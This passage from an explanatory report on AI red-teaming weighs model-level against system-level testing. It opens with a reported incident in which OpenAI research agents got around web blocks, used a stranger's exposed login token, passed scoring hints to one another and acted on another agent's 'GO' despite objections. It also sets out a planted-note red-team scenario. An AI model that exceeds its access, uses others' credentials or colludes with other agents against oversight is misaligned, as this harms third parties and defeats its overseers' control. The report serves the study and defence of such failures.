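Other findings are less certain. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They found it often made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and response, so the account of what staff knew and did comes mainly from OpenAI.

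California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of agents during testing, and that OpenAI then withheld details. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and a court order changing the company's practices.

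According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

OpenAI accepts that the monitors were off and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, but it does not accept that it deceived anyone. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." The events of May and June partly support this, because some staff had already seen agents get around the restrictions. Those events don't establish what the people who approved the restart on July 7 knew.

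Some public statements about the break-in are also imprecise. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released" by OpenAI in July, but the model behind most of the attack was for internal research only.

### What a test of one agent could have shown

A test of one agent could have revealed much of the problem. On May 8, an agent whose task depended on web pages it could not open tried on its own to get around the block. Five days later, another agent used a stranger's exposed login token to look for a missing file on Hugging Face. Testers could have seen the same persistence by giving one agent an impossible task and plenty of time.

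They would also have needed to test the agent with the right software and instructions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, so results from one setting would be a poor guide to the other.

Some of what happened did require more than one agent. Agents that were nearly out of time ended their runs in ways that sent the others information about the scorer. An agent working alone would have gained nothing from this, because OpenAI shut each agent down once it submitted an answer.

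Agents also treated one another's messages as permission. One had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but it went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Occasionally, agents restrained one another instead. When one suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it.

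It is harder to say how much worse the group made things overall. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But they had no comparison group of isolated agents, and they say some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Security flaws in the software and the individual agents' willingness to break rules also contributed to the break-in, so it was not purely an interaction failure.

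### Experiments with several agents

Researchers can separate these effects more carefully in a controlled setting. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which AI agents acting for 100 customers dealt with agents acting for 300 businesses. The best models came close to the optimal outcome for customers, but only when the search tool returned ideal results. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous for a business as making a better offer.

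A tester could find that bias with a single customer agent by showing it the same offers in different orders. In a market, the bias would give businesses a reason to spend money on replying faster instead of improving what they sell. As with herding among AI traders, a habit that looks minor in one agent can change how a whole market works.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) is closer to the Hugging Face incident because the agents had real tools, including email, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using and attacking the agents, and the study describes 11 cases. Many failures, such as an agent obeying someone other than its owner or revealing private information, needed only one agent and one person. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. The researchers chose the cases as illustrations, so the study does not show how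 common each failure is.

Taken with the July incident, these experiments suggest how large a test needs to be for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Smallest test likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks the rules when its task is impossible | One agent with an impossible task and plenty of time |
| An agent takes the first offer it receives | One agent that sees the same offers in several orders |
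| An agent drops an objection because another tells it to go ahead | One agent and a message written by the testers |
| One agent's discovery reaches hundreds of others | Many agents with a shared service |
| Staff see a warning and let the run continue | The agents and the people who supervise them |

The third row is an easy compromise, since testers can imitate a second agent by planting its message. But they would have to guess what that agent might write, and few people would have guessed that agents would ask one another to sacrifice their own runs.

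### Testing the agents and the test

Suppose the benefits agency uses 200 AI agents, each of which handles its own claims and can read the others' case notes. A red team could plant a note in a copy of the system saying that the income check is broken and that agents should treat every claimant as having passed. The team would count how many agents follow the note and how many repeat it in their own notes. It would then run the same claims with agents that can read the planted note but not one another's notes. The difference between the two results would show how much the agents' communication adds to the original error.

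The agency would have to examine the test environment before starting. A hazard analysis like the one applied to Knight would cover every service the agents share, because a fault in one could connect agents that the diagram shows as separate. It would also cover the staff on call. The red team could test their response by having one agent leave a harmless message where no agent should be able to write, then timing how long they take to notice and stop the run.

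## Do tests of the model alone miss failures of the system?

A test of one agent could have revealed some of what went wrong in the Hugging Face break-in, but not all of it. Some AI researchers conclude from cases like this that testers should concentrate on the whole system of people, software and rules, because harm depends on how the parts combine. Others would prioritize testing the model, because any dangerous ability it has will be present in every product that uses it.

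### Arguments for testing the system

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the boldest case for focusing on the whole system rather than the model alone, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their two main premises are that whether an output causes harm usually depends on how someone uses it, and that the model usually lacks the information to predict that use. If both are true, no amount of training can make a model reliably refuse harmful requests.

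A phishing email, for example, may read like an ordinary work email, with a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The danger is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. Suppose criminals make ten of every 1,000 requests for such emails and word them like everyone else's. The model can refuse those ten only by refusing the other 990. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as scanners that check emails for malicious links.

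They make the same point about biological weapons and disinformation. Information about pathogens is already online, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells safely and spreading the result. Most questions about those steps are ordinary biology questions. On disinformation, they cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. A model that never produced false statements could still help someone write such posts.

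The second premise is weaker for today's agents than for the chatbots of 2024. If a criminal asks one agent to build a fake login page, write the email and send it, the agent receives the whole plan and could refuse. But the criminal can divide the work among several accounts or models, so that no agent receives enough of the plan to have a reason to refuse.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions. Some content, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so developers should train models to refuse to produce it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that studying models makes sense when the concern is that people will rely on bad legal or medical advice. The Oxford trial suggests they conceded too much here, since the models' own answers poorly predicted what their users concluded.

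In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that what counts as harmful depends on the product. A violent scene may be fine in a tool for novelists but not in a maths tutor for children, so a test of the underlying model has no single right answer. Giving a model tools adds further risks. An agent that saves a password in a browser does no harm on its user's own computer but could do a lot of harm on a public one.

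The authors work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They use "product" for an application that people can use, and "system" for the product together with its users, monitoring and staff. A system has defences that a model lacks. For example, a company can ban a user who keeps making harmful requests, or fix a weakness before many people exploit it. Testing only the model may therefore overstate a system's danger as well as understate it.

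*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Microsoft's red-teaming work, reports that one model can have different weaknesses in different applications, and that some weaknesses have nothing to do with the model. In one video-processing service, for example, an outdated software component could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious video. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues more generally that attackers target the weakest part of a system, so a red team that tests only the AI, or only the ordinary software, isn't imitating them. Cases like the video service show that such failures happen, but not how often.

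Singh and colleagues take the widest view of the system. They draw on research into disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which routine practices played a part. They reason that human, technical and organisational causes are often intertwined, so a red team should examine the organisation that built a model and the society that will use it. They also object that public red-teaming events let people test only finished systems. A participant in such an event at the benefits agency can show that the model misreads payslips, but it is too late to question whether the agency should use a model to sort claims.

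### Arguments for testing the model

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes the main case for the other side. It was written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups. The paper starts from the observation that general-purpose models often gain abilities that their developers neither planned nor predicted. Such an ability could be dangerous even if the product looks harmless. For instance, a regulator who examined only a homework helper's intended use might not discover that the model behind it can break into computers.

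"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals itself. Examples of extreme harm are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rule deliberately ignores the context in which a model is used, because a developer can't know every context in advance.

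This is a reasonable response to Narayanan and Kapoor when a single failure would be catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 products use the same model, and each has a 0.5% chance that its safeguards will fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A thorough test of any one product would show that it was 99.5% safe. That could be good enough for a product whose failures are minor, but not for one where a single failure could kill thousands of people. In that case, before the model reaches any of the products, the developer needs to know what it can do.

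Developers can also run model tests during training and pause if the results are alarming, whereas a full system test has to wait until the system exists. The July break-in is a good argument for testing early, because no customer would ever have tested the internal research model behind most of it.

Openly released models also make it harder to rely on system tests. Such a model may have thousands of deployers, or none that a regulator can find, and nobody can monitor or ban the people who run it privately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these models are harder to red-team, because users can remove safeguards with a little further training. A realistic test has to include that training.

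*Deep Ignorance* (2025) explores defending a model by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. This makes it harder for someone to restore the missing knowledge through further training, but the model may still be able to use that knowledge if a search tool supplies it. A test of the model alone would miss this weakness, so even a defence built into the model needs to be tested with tools attached.

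Narayanan and Kapoor would judge an open model by its marginal risk, or how much it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. They considered this risk low for automatically finding software flaws and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. Their judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, before AI was finding as many flaws as banks now have to deal with. Updating it would require, among other things, a new test of what the models can do.

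Model tests are also cheaper than trials with human participants, although they are not always cheap. Shevlane and colleagues note that computers can run many of them automatically. Apollo Research (2024), which tests AI models, says that a small team may need several months of full-time work to develop one good set of tests, but the set can be reused. If four people spend three months on a set and then run it on 12 models, development takes one person-month per model. A trial like Oxford's would have to recruit new participants each time.

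### Three kinds of failure

People who favor testing the model alone and people who favor testing the whole system each tend to argue from the failures their preferred tests can find. Much of the apparent conflict goes away when failures are sorted by whether they show up in the model alone or only in the whole system.

| Where the failure is visible | Example at the benefits agency | Arguments that concern it |
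|---|---|---|
| In the model alone | The model passes a common type of forged payslip | Shevlane and colleagues on dangerous abilities |
| Only in combination | Caseworkers stop checking claims that the model has passed | Narayanan and Kapoor on misuse; Wang and colleagues; Bullwinkel and colleagues |
| Only at scale or over time | Yearly retraining on appeals makes the model too lenient | Singh and colleagues on society and routine practices |

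*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar division into capability, human interaction and systemic impact, and illustrates it with misinformation. Testing the model can show how often it makes false statements. Whether people believe them depends on who reads them and whether the application labels them clearly, and any damage to public trust depends partly on whether fact-checking institutions exist.

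Some harms affect many people at scale but are too rare for an ordinary trial to detect. Suppose a new model raises the agency's rate of wrongful refusals from 2% to 2.2%. In a trial with 500 eligible claimants, that would mean about 11 wrongful refusals instead of 10, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. Among a million eligible claimants, it would mean 2,000 more people going without money. The agency would have to keep measuring after launch to detect the increase.

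The boundaries between these categories aren't fixed, because testers can turn some combination failures into model tests, for example by planting a message from another agent. But someone has to discover the combination before they can test for it this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems that behave safely in simple settings often fail in more complex ones, and that red-teaming is particularly difficult when several agents interact.

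### What the two sides still disagree about

Neither side claims that model tests are enough. Shevlane and colleagues call them necessary but not sufficient, because the tests leave out risks that depend mainly on society. They also want developers to test models both with and without added tools. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor say that red-teaming models is useful as an early warning of what attackers will be able to do. Wang and colleagues want testers to examine each safeguard both on its own and as part of the system, because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing both the model and the system, as Majumdar and colleagues do in their framework.

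Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the May 2024 essay *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that sweeping statements in favour of either are unhelpful. His argument is hard to dispute, but it gives no guidance on how an organisation should divide its budget between them.

The more serious disagreement is over what to do after an alarming model test. Shevlane and colleagues think such a result may justify delaying training or withholding a model. Narayanan and Kapoor would use it mainly to strengthen defences elsewhere, because they believe people can always misuse a capable model.

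The better response depends partly on what is stopping attackers now. If would-be bioterrorists mainly lack laboratory skills and equipment, a model that only recites facts about pathogens adds little danger, while one that can coach a beginner through the laboratory work adds much more. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an OpenAI study for comparing a model with the internet as a source of information without examining the later laboratory steps. In a better study, researchers would watch people attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI. This would test people and a model together to find out how much a model-level result matters.

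Email scanners and lists of blocked websites have improved gradually over a couple of decades. If a dangerous ability spreads in months, defences outside the model may not be ready, and withholding the model could give defenders time to prepare. Withholding it would help less if a competitor released an equally capable model soon afterwards, as in RAND's European exercises.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) found that most safety evaluations focus on the model and ignore the context of use. In the interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, only three participants said they had developed attacks that run over several turns of conversation. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) notes that people still use fixed benchmarks to help decide whether to release or buy AI systems. The benefits agency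 could therefore easily choose a supplier based on scores that don't measure anything about its own caseworkers.

### Why organisations rarely test the whole system

One obstacle to testing the whole system is access. The agency's supplier knows how it trained the model but can't see the payment system or watch the caseworkers. The agency can do both, but it may not be allowed to examine the model, or even be told when the supplier changes it. An outside researcher may have access to neither the model nor the agency's operations. A contract could give a red team access to every part, but the agency would need to negotiate this before signing.

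Realistic tests are also expensive to build. Wang and colleagues say that testing an agent properly may require imitation websites, virtual computers, simulated network traffic and other AI models. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024) discusses worries about the cost of tests with people, whether other researchers can repeat them, and whether the participants resemble real users.

Getting people's consent without spoiling the test is harder. Caseworkers who know that forged claims will arrive on Tuesday will look more carefully that day. The agency could ask them to agree to unannounced tests during the year, and could promise not to use the results to discipline anyone. A test that slows the queue could also delay money that real claimants need for food. The red team can forge papers for invented claimants, but it has to limit the effect on real ones.

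Even a model test can involve people who haven't agreed to it. Shevlane and colleagues describe how testers had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help with odd jobs. Weidinger and colleagues write that testing whether a system treats groups equally may require sensitive personal data. People in those groups may reasonably object to the extra surveillance, even when it is meant to protect them.

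There is no agreed pass mark either. Wang and colleagues show that a score can easily mislead. A red team that makes one attack and succeeds can report a failure rate of 100%. If it makes 99 more and they all fail, the rate drops to 1%, although the model is the same. An agency could fix the list of attacks in advance to make scores comparable, but then its testers couldn't adapt as real attackers do. Severity also matters, because one set of working instructions for a biological weapon may be worse than a hundred minor violations.

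Finally, no one may be responsible for testing the whole system. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that model developers should lead the testing of capabilities, companies that build applications should test how people use them, and governments and other outside groups should assess wider effects. This division is sensible, but it can miss failures that involve more than one part of the system. The agency's supplier tests its model, the payment contractor tests its servers, and managers check the caseworkers' decisions. None of them is responsible for testing what happens when the model passes a forged claim and one server has missed an update.

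Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a problem of incentives. If a company discovers that criminals can use its model for hacking and it can't prevent this, it must either withhold the model or admit that it is releasing it anyway, so it may prefer not to look. They propose that outside groups lead this kind of red-teaming, but warn that those groups' funders may have interests of their own. The Bank of England avoided part of this problem in its market exercise because it was responsible for the stability of the whole system and didn't grade the firms. Most AI deployments have no equivalent body.

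### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to companies that develop general-purpose models, companies that supply AI systems for particular uses ("providers"), and organisations that use those systems ("deployers"). The strictest rules on particular uses apply to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. High-risk systems also include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

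The AI Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports, and to AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body.

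The table summarises the main testing and monitoring duties in the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, with the amended dates.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce large-scale risks | August 2025 |
| Providers of high-risk systems | Test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance; monitor its performance afterwards | December 2027 or August 2028 |
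| Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend use if it presents a serious risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Singh and colleagues note that developers of these models must disclose how they have tested them adversarially. The Act's clearest requirement for adversarial testing therefore covers the model, and it already applies. The rules for high-risk systems come closer to a system-level test, but they take effect later and don't explicitly require adversarial testing of the whole sociotechnical system.

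The Act partly addresses the missing pass mark by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to set thresholds that suit the system's purpose before testing it. But the provider largely chooses those thresholds, and they apply to the AI system it sells, not to what the customer connects to it.

If the benefits agency were in the EU, it would be a deployer under the Act, and also a provider if it built the model itself. As a public body, it would have to assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights before first using the system. It would also have to appoint people with the training and authority to oversee the model. But the Act would not require it to add forged claims to the queue and count how many those people caught. It could meet its duties as a deployer without learning whether its caseworkers miss 10% or 80% of the bad claims the model passes.

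Ordinary monitoring might eventually reveal the problem, but only if the agency has evidence other than appeals to show which claims were sound. The EU already requires more than ordinary monitoring from important financial firms, which generally have to let testers attack their live systems at least every three years.
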